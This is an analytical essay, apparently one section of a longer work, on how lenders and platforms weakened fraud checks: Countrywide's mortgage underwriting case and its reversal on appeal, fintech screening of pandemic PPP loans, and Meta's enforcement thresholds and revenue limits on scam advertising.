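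The comparison weakens the claim that removing underwriters caused the defects, but it does not show that HSSL loans were good. The government said that, had the judge admitted the evidence, it would have argued that the other loans went through a similar process. If so, both groups lacked the same safeguard, and comparing them reveals little about its value. The corporate auditors found a much higher defect rate in Mairone's division than elsewhere, which supports the claim that removing underwriters caused defects. But those results were initial, and the division, a former subprime lender, may have had riskier borrowers.

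The case is much stronger evidence about the managers' decisions than about the effect of the process. They removed a safeguard, received measurements suggesting serious problems, and responded by giving those measurements less influence. They would have taken the same risk even if the loans had turned out no worse than the rest.

### The verdict and the reversal

The jury found Countrywide, Bank of America and Mairone liable in October 2013. Although the case was civil, the government had to prove that the defendants had broken the criminal statutes on mail or wire fraud. In July 2014 Rakoff ordered the bank to pay $1.27 billion and Mairone $1 million.

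The judge based the bank's penalty on what Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had paid for the loans. He left out 11,057 loans from branches that generally did not use HSSL, which brought the total to $2.96 billion. He then set the penalty at 42.8% of that total, because experts had judged that share of the loans defective. A bank spokesman said the penalty bore "no relation" to the limited programme, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Bank of America's Countrywide ordered to pay $1.3 billion* (2014).

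The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned the judgment in *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc.* (2016). The judges gave the example of a manufacturer that signs a five-year contract to supply widgets of a certain standard, intending to keep its word. Its production later goes wrong, and it knowingly ships substandard widgets without telling the buyer. This is a deliberate breach of contract, but the promise was not fraudulent because the manufacturer meant to keep it when it signed.

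Countrywide had signed its contracts before HSSL began. The government argued that Countrywide repeated its promise about loan quality with every sale. It did not try to prove that anyone had intended to break the promise when the contracts were signed, and it identified no later false statement to the buyers. The judges read the contracts as a single promise, made at signing, about the quality that future loans would have on delivery. They noted that the parties had also agreed on a remedy, which required Countrywide to buy back defective loans.

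Courts reviewing a verdict in this way must read the evidence in favour of the side that won, and on that reading the judges described an "intentional breach". Their decision neither cleared the managers of knowingly selling bad loans nor independently confirmed the facts. Because the legal point settled the appeal, the judges did not decide whether Rakoff should have let the jury hear the comparison with other loans. They also left open whether staying silent about a known defect can be fraud, since nobody had asked the jury to consider that.

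The appeals court refused to rehear the case in August 2016, and the Justice Department let the deadline for a further appeal pass that November, according to Law360. In practice, a seller could remove its own checks, knowingly sell loans that fell short of the contract, and owe the buyer a refund but no fraud penalty. The refund is a weak deterrent because the buyer has to find the bad loans before claiming it.

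### Do lenders check less when they sell the loan?

Countrywide's conduct fits the theory that lenders screen borrowers less carefully when someone else will bear the loss, but one company's example is not enough to test it. Comparing loans that lenders sell with loans they keep is not a reliable test either, because the two groups may differ in other ways. A good test would compare nearly identical borrowers, some of whose loans are easier to sell.

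In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) compared borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620. The borrowers had subprime mortgages that lenders had securitized, meaning that the loans went into a pool and investors bought rights to the payments. According to the paper, investors followed a rule of thumb that made loans with scores of 620 or more easier to sell. A borrower with a score of 621 is hardly different from one with 619, so any sudden change in defaults at 620 should come from how the lender treated them.

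Among loans with little documentation, Keys and colleagues found about twice as many securitized loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 defaulted about 10% to 25% more often, even though their borrowers had slightly better scores. The researchers concluded that lenders had checked these loans less carefully because they were easier to sell.

The effect appeared only in loans where a lender's own effort could matter because they depended on "soft" information, which a credit score does not capture. One example is whether a stated income is believable, a judgement Countrywide had handed to loan specialists under HSSL.

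Bubb and Kaufman (2011) defended a different explanation for the jump, which they had first proposed in 2009. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told lenders to use credit scores to decide how carefully to examine an application. The two companies' research had linked about half of all defaults to borrowers with scores below 620, as The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis* explained. A lender might sensibly follow such a rule even for loans it meant to keep, because a careful review costs roughly the same for every applicant but prevents more losses among riskier ones. Above some score, the review is no longer worth its cost. Borrowers just above the cutoff would then get less scrutiny and default more often, whoever ended up owning their loans.

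The two explanations differ on whether the share of loans that lenders sold should jump at 620. It should if 620 mattered because it made loans easier to sell. Bubb and Kaufman checked this in a sample of mostly loans that qualified for sale to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share sold did not. This check was impossible with the original study's data, which covered only loans already sold.

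Keys and his co-authors objected that this mixed loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans sold to private investors, and that the 620 rule applied only to loans with little documentation. Three of them, Keys, Seru and Vig, used data on loans that banks had kept as well as sold in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012). They again found weaker screening in subprime loans with little documentation, and linked it both to how many loans lenders sold and to how quickly they could sell them. Lenders' screening weakened on details that they did not report to investors.

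Economists on both sides agree that lenders examined borrowers with credit scores below 620 more closely, and that defaults rose at 620, where the closer review stopped. This supports the view that human review prevents some bad loans, which Countrywide's own records could not establish. The economists disagree about why the closer review stopped at 620. Bubb and Kaufman's results cast doubt on using the jump in defaults as evidence that selling loans makes lenders careless. But the results do not show that selling loans is harmless, because a lender could relax its checks at every score, which would not produce a jump at 620.

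Congress acted on the theory in 2010, while economists were still debating it. Section 941 of the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, required regulators to make firms that securitize loans keep at least 5% of the credit risk, with an exemption for mortgages that met standards for safer lending.

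## Pandemic loans through fintech companies, 2020 to 2021: fraud checks when the government bears the loss

The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which the US government ran from April 2020 to May 2021, lent nearly $800 billion to help small businesses survive the pandemic. The government guaranteed every loan in full, so lenders carried almost none of the loss, whereas Countrywide could be made to buy back a bad mortgage. The government also paid a fee for each loan. Many lenders left checking applicants to technology companies, which often took most of the fee. At least tens of billions of dollars probably went to people who had no right to the money.

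The most detailed account of these companies is *We Are Not the Fraud Police*, a report that the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published in December 2022. The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff wrote it after reading more than 83,000 pages of internal documents. The title comes from a remark that a former loan reviewer attributed to managers.

### Fees, guarantees and who did the checking

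Businesses with fewer than 500 employees could borrow up to $10 million, depending on the size of their payroll. They did not have to repay the loan if they spent it on wages, rent and other approved costs. The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that ran the programme, distributed the money through about 5,500 private lenders.

Lenders did not have to judge whether a borrower could repay. They had to confirm that they had received the borrower's signed statements and payroll documents, check the average monthly payroll, and follow the anti-money-laundering rules, which generally meant verifying new customers' identities.

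A lender earned a fee only if it made the loan. At first the fee was 5% on a loan of up to $350,000 and a lower percentage on larger ones. In December 2020 Congress raised the fee on loans of $50,000 or less to half the loan or $2,500, whichever was smaller, because banks had neglected the smallest businesses. The fee for a $20,000 loan rose from $1,000 to $2,500.

In the model from the opening section, the lender's share of the harm was close to zero, so making a loan was more profitable than refusing it, however likely fraud was. On a $20,000 loan that was certain to be fraudulent, the lender and its partners gained $2,500 and taxpayers lost $22,500. The lender's share was slightly above zero because a lender that ignored the identity rules risked penalties. The chief executive of one lender, Celtic Bank, was worried enough to write that the industry should press the SBA to accept the fraud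 risk.

Some fintech companies, which offer financial services through software, made loans under the programme themselves, while others screened applications for a lender. Under SBA rules, the lender remained responsible for evaluating its loans from day to day. The arrangement resembled the delegated approval behind Boeing's MCAS flight software, but with an extra step, because the agency relied on lenders, which relied on contractors.

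### Blueacorn

A group of Arizona entrepreneurs founded Blueacorn in April 2020 to handle PPP loans. In 2021 it screened applications for two lenders, Capital Plus and Prestamos, which paid it $1.08 billion in fees. The subcommittee obtained Blueacorn's accounts.

| Use of the money | Amount | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing firm run by members of Blueacorn's leadership | $666 million | Over 60% |
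| Profits paid to the owners | $258 million | 24% |
| Technology | $51.6 million | 4.75% |
| Checking eligibility | $13.7 million | 1.26% |
| Fraud prevention | $8.7 million | 0.79% |

Blueacorn spent about $5 on fraud prevention for each of the roughly 1.7 million applications it reviewed. It received more than $1,400 for each of the roughly 739,000 it sent on for funding.

A former contractor said that managers told reviewers a file should take less than 30 seconds. Other instructions allowed up to two minutes. These accounts come from people who spoke anonymously, but Blueacorn's written guide for reviewers supports them. In the guide, Blueacorn complained that staff were marking too many documents as fraudulent and told them that if they had doubts but were not certain, "the rule of thumb is to accept it". It told them to flag only "extremely obvious fraud", such as an application from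 Ronald McDonald, and not to compare driving licences with pictures of genuine ones.

Blueacorn replied that ordinary reviewers could spot only the crudest fake documents, and that it had specialists for the rest. This is plausible, but the specialists saw only applications that a reviewer or someone else had already flagged. Another layer of checks began on 11 June 2021, after the programme had ended.

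Blueacorn also changed its automated identity check. In late March 2021 it began asking applicants questions that only the real person should be able to answer, such as which of several addresses they had lived at. Many failed, and within weeks Blueacorn made a less demanding product its main check. It kept the questions for people who failed the new check or looked suspicious later. Honest people forget old addresses, so the change may have corrected some false positives. The subcommittee cited no measurement of how many who failed were honest.

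Large loans were exempted from checks because of the fees they earned. One founder ran a separate channel, "VIPPP", and told a contractor that one of its files did not need a spot-check. On another occasion, according to the contractor's representatives, the founder asked a reviewer to submit large loans without following the usual steps. A $1.9 million loan that the founder was eager to close carried a 3% fee of $57,000. It would take at least 22 small loans to earn as much.

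The lenders did little to check Blueacorn's work. Capital Plus, which had 34 full-time employees, could not tell the subcommittee how many of its 521,000 Blueacorn applications its own staff had reviewed. Prestamos reviewed by hand each of the roughly 3,100 loans it made without Blueacorn, but only spot-checked the 434,000 it made through Blueacorn. Prestamos's president said it had taken on so much because nobody else was serving poorer communities.

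### Womply

Womply, which sold marketing software to small businesses, collected more than $2 billion in fees for finding and screening applicants. Its largest partner, the lender Harvest, had spent about half an hour on each loan in 2020. After hiring Womply, Harvest looked at only a sample of applications, and soon stopped that too.

Other partners complained. In March 2021, DreamSpring reported tax returns with obvious signs of fraud. In April, it said it had to review larger samples, which slowed its lending. In May, Benworth wrote of "rampant fraud" among more than 200,000 applications. The chief executive of Fountainhead later described Womply's system as "put together with duct tape and gum".

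These lenders had reason to blame Womply, because they were legally responsible for the loans and some were in dispute with it. But DreamSpring and Benworth complained while the programme was still running, when slower lending cost them fees. Womply did reject some applicants, and sent lenders about 70% of the 3.7 million applications it received.

Several of Womply's contracts weakened the lenders' own checks by penalizing lenders that did not fund a set value of loans each week. A lender that stopped to investigate could therefore lose its fee and also owe Womply money. Womply called itself a "technology service provider" and argued that the SBA's rules for companies doing lenders' work did not apply to it.

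### Kabbage and Bluevine

Blueacorn and Womply were new to this work, but Kabbage and Bluevine had financed small businesses for years. Both joined the programme in April 2020, under the same rules and fees.

| | Kabbage | Bluevine |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2009 | 2013 |
| PPP loans or businesses served | Over 310,000 loans | Over 300,000 businesses |
| Lender | Partner banks, and Kabbage itself for over half its volume | Partner banks only |
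| Response to fraud in mid-2020 | Halved its risk and account review staff and hired temporary contractors | Added screening software and manual review |
| Outside supervision | Banks complained, and some left | Celtic Bank held regular meetings and pressed for changes |

Kabbage cut the teams mainly responsible for fraud reviews from 84 people in April 2020 to 42 by June. It lent about $1.6 billion in May and $1.5 billion in June. Contractors replaced some of the lost capacity, but executives discussed setting them strict hourly output targets.

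In July an analyst asked about several applications from one device. A risk manager answered that staff should not judge fraud as they would for Kabbage's own lending, because "the risk here is not ours". Managers also disagreed about when to refuse a loan. In June one had told reviewers to decline unless they were completely sure an applicant was genuine. Six weeks later another said that if the documents were complete and not forged, reviewers needed a convincing reason to decline. The change moved the burden of proof onto reviewers who wanted to stop a payment, as had happened to NASA's engineers.

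One fraud ring's forged tax forms passed every automated check at Kabbage, even though the loan amounts were identical. The banks that received the money caught the fraud. Kabbage also funded loans to farms that did not exist, including an orange grove in Minnesota. It planned stronger controls in July, after funding more than 160,000 loans. American Express bought most of the business in October. The remaining company had one full-time anti-fraud employee while it funded another 50,000 loans in 13 weeks.

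Bluevine also began badly, approving $1.9 million for a scrap metal company that supposedly employed 69 people at the owner's home. Celtic Bank, which made many of the loans Bluevine processed, tracked fraud separately for each fintech partner and could see that Bluevine's rate was the highest. Celtic's staff met Bluevine's risk teams daily at first, then three times a week, and pressed for new software and manual reviews, which Bluevine introduced by June 2020. Celtic's monthly count of fraud cases then fell steeply. Celtic estimated that 8.54% of the money in borrowers' first loans through Bluevine was lost to fraud, compared with 0.08% in second loans, which were available from January 2021.

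### What else could explain Bluevine's improvement

The fall in cases overstates what the new controls achieved. Celtic counted cases, not the share of loans that were fraudulent, and demand for loans was falling at the same time. Kabbage's monthly lending, for example, fell by almost half between June and July 2020. The count also covered all of Celtic's PPP loans, and about a quarter of them by value did not come through Bluevine.

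Comparing first loans with second loans is no more reliable. Applicants for a second loan had already obtained a first, and lenders had presumably excluded those they had caught committing fraud. Celtic made the estimate in April 2021, when the second loans were only a few months old and some frauds had probably not been discovered.

A test that Bluevine ran at Celtic's request is more persuasive because it does not depend on the number or type of new applicants. Bluevine applied the new checks to fraudulent applications it had already approved and found that they would have stopped 78% of them. That result may also overstate the checks' effectiveness, because they were a response to those frauds and the test could not include frauds that were still undetected. The test also did not measure how many honest applicants the checks would have blocked.

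Partnering with a regulated bank did not ensure adequate fraud checks. Cross River Bank worked with both Kabbage and Bluevine, and ended its partnership with Kabbage in August 2020, partly over problems with application reviews. It reviewed Bluevine's controls periodically, but Bluevine told the subcommittee that Cross River was less "hands on" than Celtic. About 10% of Celtic's loans later showed signs of possible fraud, compared with nearly 20% of Cross River's, although the two banks also had different partners and borrowers.

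Celtic's supervision probably helped, though nobody has measured how much. The bank was under a pressure to supervise that Kabbage's risk manager did not feel. It had to report suspicious activity to the authorities within 30 days, and delays at Bluevine were making Celtic miss that deadline.

### Suspicious loans by type of lender

Fraud cases that reach court are a poor guide to which lenders approved the most fraud, because investigators may look harder at some companies than others. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, applied the same tests to the whole programme. They matched public loan records with other data and flagged a loan if it met any of four conditions:

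- The borrower claimed to be a registered business but did not appear properly in state registers.
- Several businesses had borrowed from the same home address.
- The pay per employee was abnormally high for the industry and area.
- The number of jobs differed greatly from what the borrower had told another relief programme.

The last test works because applicants could gain from making different false claims to each programme. Some reported ten employees to the other programme but only themselves to the PPP.

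Because a flag does not prove fraud, the researchers also looked for patterns that honest borrowing would be unlikely to produce. *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* (Griffin, 2022) described 938 loans of exactly $20,000 for miscellaneous crop farming in downtown Chicago. Flagged borrowers were also more likely to have a criminal record.

*Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, from the McCombs School of Business, flagged 1.41 million loans worth $64.2 billion, out of 11.5 million loans. It flagged 12% of all loans and 23% of those from fintech lenders. Since fintech lenders made about 32% of the loans, the rate at other lenders must have been around 7%. Fintech lenders' borrowers were more often self-employed, but the gap remained among similar borrowers.

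Square and Intuit, both fintech companies, had some of the lowest rates of all, so online lending was not the problem in itself. Both had established reputations and already knew many of their customers. The rate at fintech lenders rose during the programme, reaching 25% in the last month, even though there was less urgency by then and lenders had had a year to improve. New companies had also entered, and the fee for small loans had gone up. Griffin runs a consulting firm that investigates financial fraud, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject, but the study's main data are public.

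### How much the government's rules explain

According to ProPublica, Kabbage said it had followed changing rules in good faith during a national crisis, and accused the subcommittee of deciding on its conclusion in advance. Its head of policy had written in 2020 that the SBA's rules had created the fraud. Consultants Kabbage hired that spring found documents missing from three of the ten approved applications they tested, but concluded that its programme complied overall with the SBA's limited requirements.

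*Fintech Fraud or Federal Failure?*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, develops this defence. It points out that the SBA told lenders a "minimal review" of borrowers' calculations would be reasonable and promised to hold them harmless if they relied on borrowers' documents. The agency also let Womply take part although its chief executive had pleaded guilty in an insider trading case in 2014. On this view, Congress and the SBA deliberately removed the safeguards to get money out quickly, and the companies' failures resulted from that decision.

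Lenders had good reason to hurry in April 2020, when businesses were closing and a slow loan might have come too late. But the relief from liability was narrower than some lenders assumed. One passage that Cato quotes concerns documents for loan forgiveness, which came after the money had gone out. The duty to verify identities applied throughout. The rules explain why fraud was common across the programme, but not why Square, Intuit and Celtic did so much better than Blueacorn's partners under the same rules.

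The subcommittee's partisanship is clearest in how it divides blame between administrations. It repeatedly criticises the Trump administration's management and credits the Biden administration with progress, yet the fintech lenders' worst month was May 2021, four months after Biden took office. The evidence about the companies is more reliable because it consists largely of their own accounts and messages. PYMNTS's *US Lawmakers Say FinTechs in PPP Acted ‘Recklessly’* included replies from Bluevine, which stressed that it had adapted better than others, and Cross River, which said its partnerships had reached very small businesses that larger banks turned away.

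### Automation and access to credit

Cross River's point has strong support. Erel and Liebersohn (2020), in *Does FinTech Substitute for Banks?*, found that borrowers relied on fintech lenders more in areas with fewer bank branches. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, estimated business owners' race from their names and locations, and found that Black-owned businesses received 26.5% of fintech lenders' loans but only 3.3% of small banks' loans.

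That difference could reflect who applied where, so Howell and colleagues ran two further tests. The first compared small banks that automated their processing partway through the programme with similar banks that did not. Relative to the similar banks, the share of the automating banks' loans that went to Black-owned businesses rose by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%. The second test used about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace had sent to lenders more or less at random. Black-owned businesses were about 12% less likely than similar firms to get a loan from conventional lenders, but just as likely to get one from fintech lenders.

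The researchers concluded that automation made small loans cheaper to process, reached places without bank branches and reduced the opportunity for prejudice. They also found that differences in fraud rates could not fully explain their results. One of the five researchers worked for Ocrolus, which sells automated document analysis and supplied some of the data.

None of this required weak fraud checks. Howell and colleagues studied the automation of tasks such as taking in applications and verifying payrolls, which a lender can speed up while still investigating suspicious files. Their sample ended on 24 February 2021, before Womply's busiest months and before Blueacorn began working with Prestamos, so it supports automated lending in general better than it supports those two companies. Stricter checks could still have shut out some honest borrowers with few documents, and no study cited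 here measured how many.

### Prosecutions and supervision

By October 2022 federal prosecutors had charged more than 1,800 people in over 1,200 cases of pandemic fraud, most of them involving the PPP. Griffin told Congress that year that prosecutors had pursued fewer than one in 10,000 of the loans his study flagged, and that the SBA was forgiving more than 90% of them.

Companies that had approved the loans faced less enforcement. As of late 2022, the subcommittee had found no public record of action against lenders for failing to supervise their contractors. The Justice Department was investigating Kabbage, whose remaining business filed for bankruptcy in October 2022. The SBA suspended major fintech companies from working with it a week after the subcommittee's report came out, according to *Testimony of Nick Schwellenbach* (2022). Schwellenbach had investigated the programme for a watchdog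 group. The time limit for bringing PPP fraud charges has been extended to ten years, according to the American Bankers Association's *PPP Background*, so charges over 2021 loans remain possible until 2031.

No single agency supervised fintech companies while the programme ran. The SBA oversaw lenders and expected them to oversee their contractors, but its inspector general reported in October 2022 that the agency did not effectively track which contractors were involved in its regular loan programmes. A month later the SBA proposed opening those programmes to more fintech lenders. Schwellenbach thought this could help communities that banks had neglected, if the agency first made sure the new lenders had adequate fraud controls. The subcommittee wanted the SBA to vet contractors as well as lenders, and to monitor both continuously.

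## Meta's fraudulent advertising, 2022 to 2026: enforcement thresholds with a revenue limit

When someone on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp falls for an advertised investment scam, they lose their money, while Meta, which owns all three services, earns the price of the ad. Unlike the government that guaranteed pandemic loans, Meta has not agreed to cover losses from fraud. Advertising supplied almost all of Meta's $164.5 billion revenue in 2024.

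Most of the evidence about Meta's rules comes from investigations that Reuters published in November and December 2025, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The reporters drew on internal documents that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff wrote over four years. Reuters chose which passages to quote, and Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams".

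### How Meta prices and polices ads

When Facebook or Instagram has space to show a user an ad, software runs an auction among businesses that want to reach that user. The software also tries to match ads to the user's interests, so someone who clicks on one scam ad is likely to see more. Before the bidding, Meta's systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. Reuters found that the consequences depended on that probability and on who the advertiser was.

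| Advertiser | Meta's treatment |
|---|---|
| At least 95% likely to be committing fraud | Ban |
| Suspicious, but below 95% | Higher price to win an auction |
| Small advertiser flagged for promoting financial fraud | Block only after at least eight flags |
| Some "High Value Accounts" | No block even after more than 500 strikes |
| Client of a large Chinese partner agency | Flagged ads keep running until a person reviews them |

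Meta introduced the higher prices, called penalty bids, in 2024. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a suspected scammer bids $10 for an ad space, an honest shop bids $8, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Without a penalty, the scammer wins and pays about $8. If the software counts only 70% of the suspect's bid, the $10 becomes $7 and the shop wins. A scammer who bids $12 still wins but pays about $11.43, because 70% of $11.43 is $8. A penalty can therefore reduce the number of scam ads and also raise Meta's income from those that remain.

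Stone said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. In tests over the following months, scam reports fell and ad revenue dropped slightly, which is evidence against the accusation that Meta designed the penalty to make money. But the penalty also makes each remaining suspicious advertiser more profitable, which gives Meta less financial reason to ban them. In the opening section's example of a firm that loses 20 on a bad case, a penalty that raised the firm's margin from 10 to 14 would raise its threshold from 50% to 70%.

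In 2024, Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke Meta's rules on deceptive practices. Meta applied the penalty, raising the company's ad prices instead of banning it. Meta said it later cut ties. Reuters visited the area of the company's registered headquarters, in a mountain town nearly two hours from Beijing, and found that the address did not exist.

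### The case for a 95% threshold

A high threshold for bans protects honest advertisers. A small shop that finds its customers through Instagram could lose most of its sales after a mistaken ban, and new businesses may look suspicious just because they have no history.

Elkan's result on the costs of errors implies that, if a firm can only ban an advertiser or do nothing, waiting for 95% certainty makes sense when banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as letting a fraudulent one continue (95% divided by 5%). The penalty makes a high threshold easier to defend, because suspects below it still face a sanction. But a ratio of 19 to 1 is hard to justify when victims may lose their savings, and Meta had milder options than a ban, such as holding ads until the advertiser proved its identity.

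The threshold also applied only to what Meta defined as a violation, so a more sensitive fraud score would not have helped with scams that its rules allowed. In 2024 Singapore's police sent the company 146 examples of scams. Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its policies and that the rest violated the spirit of the rules "but not the letter". The rest included offers of 80% off a designer brand and ads for fake concert tickets.

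The strike limits are harder to defend than the threshold. A large advertiser runs more ads and so collects more mistaken strikes, which means a limit of eight may be too low for it. Meta could have allowed for this by basing the limit on the share of an advertiser's ads that broke the rules. Instead, it tolerated more than 500 strikes from some big spenders, in effect exempting valuable customers, much as Blueacorn did with its separate channel for large loans.

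In 2025, one employee tried to draw attention to the problem by circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Colleagues praised the idea. Reuters checked five of the accounts in one report and found two still active more than six months later. Meta removed them after Reuters asked.

### How much revenue safety staff could give up

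In 2022 Meta classed scam ads as "low severity". It told staff to focus on impostors posing as celebrities or big brands, who might upset public figures and advertisers and so threaten revenue. Layoffs then weakened enforcement, and by the first half of 2023 Meta had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. Stone said the company had since substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads.

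By late 2024 Meta had estimated how much money was involved.

| Item in Meta's internal documents | Amount |
|---|---|
| Projected 2024 revenue from ads for scams and banned goods | About $16 billion, or 10.1% of the total |
| Annual revenue from scam ads with clear signs of fraud | About $7 billion |
| Expected regulatory fines | Up to $1 billion |
| Revenue that the team vetting advertisers could give up, first half of 2025 | 0.15% of the total, or about $135 million |
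| Possible annual or one-off cost of making Meta liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain | Up to $9.3 billion |

Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later found the true figure to be lower, but declined to give it. The $7 billion estimate covers only the ads Meta itself considered higher risk, so it is a better basis for comparison.

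The $135 million limit is 0.15% of Meta's revenue of roughly $90 billion in the first half of 2025. The manager in charge urged staff to be cautious and told them, "We have specific revenue guardrails." The limit capped how much the safeguard could cost Meta, whereas the limits at JPMorgan and Knight capped how much risk the business could take.

A revenue guardrail like this can determine the threshold, however accurate the fraud score is. Suppose advertisers scoring between 90% and 95% bring in $100 million in half a year, and those scoring between 80% and 90% bring in another $300 million. Staff could ban the first group and stay within the $135 million limit, but also banning the second would far exceed it, even though at least 80% of that group would be fraudsters if the scores were accurate. Because the guardrail also counted revenue from honest ads blocked by mistake, every false positive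 reduced the amount of scam advertising staff could block.

The higher-risk ads earned about $3.5 billion in six months, so $135 million was less than 4% of their revenue. Staff could probably have blocked more than 4% of the ads, because another advertiser usually fills the space and Meta loses only the difference in price. Meta was also aiming for a much larger reduction. After presenting a plan to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, in October 2024, executives set out to cut the share of Meta's revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

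Those targets give some support to Stone's statement that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. No one has described software that enforced it. But the manager's message shows that staff were supposed to take it into account, and a budget can restrain people even if nothing automatically blocks them from exceeding it.

### Why the expected fines did little to lower the threshold

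In a November 2024 document, staff wrote that six months of revenue from ads with higher legal risk, about $3.5 billion, would almost certainly exceed "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". According to Reuters, the same document recorded that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

Meta's threshold depends less on the size of a fine than on whether the fine grows with the number of scams. If Meta expects to pay $1 billion whatever it does, blocking one more suspicious advertiser loses the revenue from that advertiser's ads without reducing the fine. Even if Meta owed the full $1 billion every year and the amount rose in proportion to the higher-risk ads, the fine would take only about 14 cents of each dollar those ads earned.

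Unlike the fines, liability for users' losses would increase with each successful scam, which would lead Meta to lower its threshold. The internal estimate of up to $9.3 billion suggests that Meta expected such a rule in Europe and Britain to cost much more than the fines.

### The Chinese advertising agencies

China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta's sales to these advertisers rose from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024, more than a tenth of its revenue. Meta calculated that about 19% of the 2024 sales came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta's two largest advertisers, the Chinese retailers Shein and Temu, were not the source of the problem.

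Meta sold most of these ads through 11 large agencies and paid them commissions of roughly 10%. It also gave the agencies a protection called "mistake prevention". When software flagged one of their ads, the ad stayed up until an employee reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Staff wrote that the delay was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives".

Review by staff can spare an honest advertiser from a software error, but Meta let a suspicious ad run until a member of staff removed it, so bad ads would run for longer when staff were busy. Citigroup's trading controls instead held a suspicious order until a member of staff released it, which meant that good orders would be delayed.

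Horwitz tested the system in November 2025 with ads offering investors an implausible return of 10% a week. He hired three smaller agencies, paying no more than $30 to set up each account, and told them he did not intend to follow Meta's rules. The ads reached more than 20,000 people and drew over three dozen inquiries. An earlier test without a protected agency had confirmed that Meta could shut down flagged ads immediately. One reporter's purchase cannot show how often such ads get through, but it confirms that smaller resellers were selling the protected accounts to outsiders. Meta then took down its public partner directory and began a review.

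### What happened when Meta cracked down in China

In 2024 Meta set up an anti-fraud team for its Chinese business. Over the second half of the year, the share of China revenue from banned ads fell from 19% to 9%. Late in 2024 the team paused its work. Staff attributed the pause to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck [Mark Zuckerberg]". Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

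The rise after the team's work ended makes this better evidence than a fall alone would be, because a decline in banned ads with some unrelated cause would have been less likely to reverse just after enforcement weakened. But Meta made other changes at the same time. It shelved other measures that had worked in tests and lifted a 2023 freeze on verifying new Chinese agencies. Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, put the number of reinstated agencies at 4,000. They brought in an annualized $240 million, about half of it from ads that broke Meta's rules. Stone said that Meta restored the freeze in late 2024 because of the misconduct.

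Seasonal changes in spending could also have affected the percentages, since honest retailers advertise heavily before Christmas and scams from China fall during the October holiday. These explanations leave the size of the team's effect uncertain, but they do not make it likely that the team had no effect.

Stone said that the team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Moving staff from one country to a worldwide programme can be sensible if it prevents more harm elsewhere. In February 2025, however, managers dropped the aim of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world and aimed instead to keep China's share of global harm steady. Stone said this was part of focusing on the most serious risks worldwide.

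Based on 2024 sales, cutting the share of banned ads by ten percentage points would remove about $1.8 billion of revenue a year, or $900 million in six months. That is almost seven times the guardrail for the first half of 2025, though other advertisers would replace some of the lost revenue.

An exchange in May 2025 gives more direct evidence of motive. Staff had found 800 accounts that ran $28 million of prohibited ads in one month, more than three-quarters of it through protected accounts. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts worth $2.8 million a month, but first wanted to check that colleagues in charge of ad growth would not object. Stone said the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

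### Taiwan's fine for each ad

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 requiring platforms to verify the identity of anyone advertising financial products. Regulators gave Meta the extra time it asked for but were not satisfied with what it did next. In 2024 they extended the requirement to all advertisers and, according to Meta's staff, threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad.

Before the change, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan broke its rules, and those ads were worth $342 million a year. Just 1,900 fines would cancel that revenue. An unverified ad that would earn $1,000 is worth running only if the chance of a fine is below about 0.6%. Meta's staff calculated that the fines for ignoring the rule would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, so even leaving the market would be cheaper. Meta verified its advertisers before the deadline.

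Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations. The threat of larger fines there still worked because the potential total grew with each ad, while the expected $1 billion in fines elsewhere was small compared with Meta's revenue from scams.

Meta's tests found that verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore, which has a similar rule, by as much as 29%. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported much larger falls over a year, of 96% in investment scam ads and 94% in ads impersonating someone. Both could be right, for several reasons:

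- Meta measured the immediate effect, while the ministry looked at a whole year.
- The ministry counted two types of scam that its rules particularly targeted.
- Taiwan had also introduced its own AI system for scanning ads, a portal for public complaints and partnerships with companies to detect scams.

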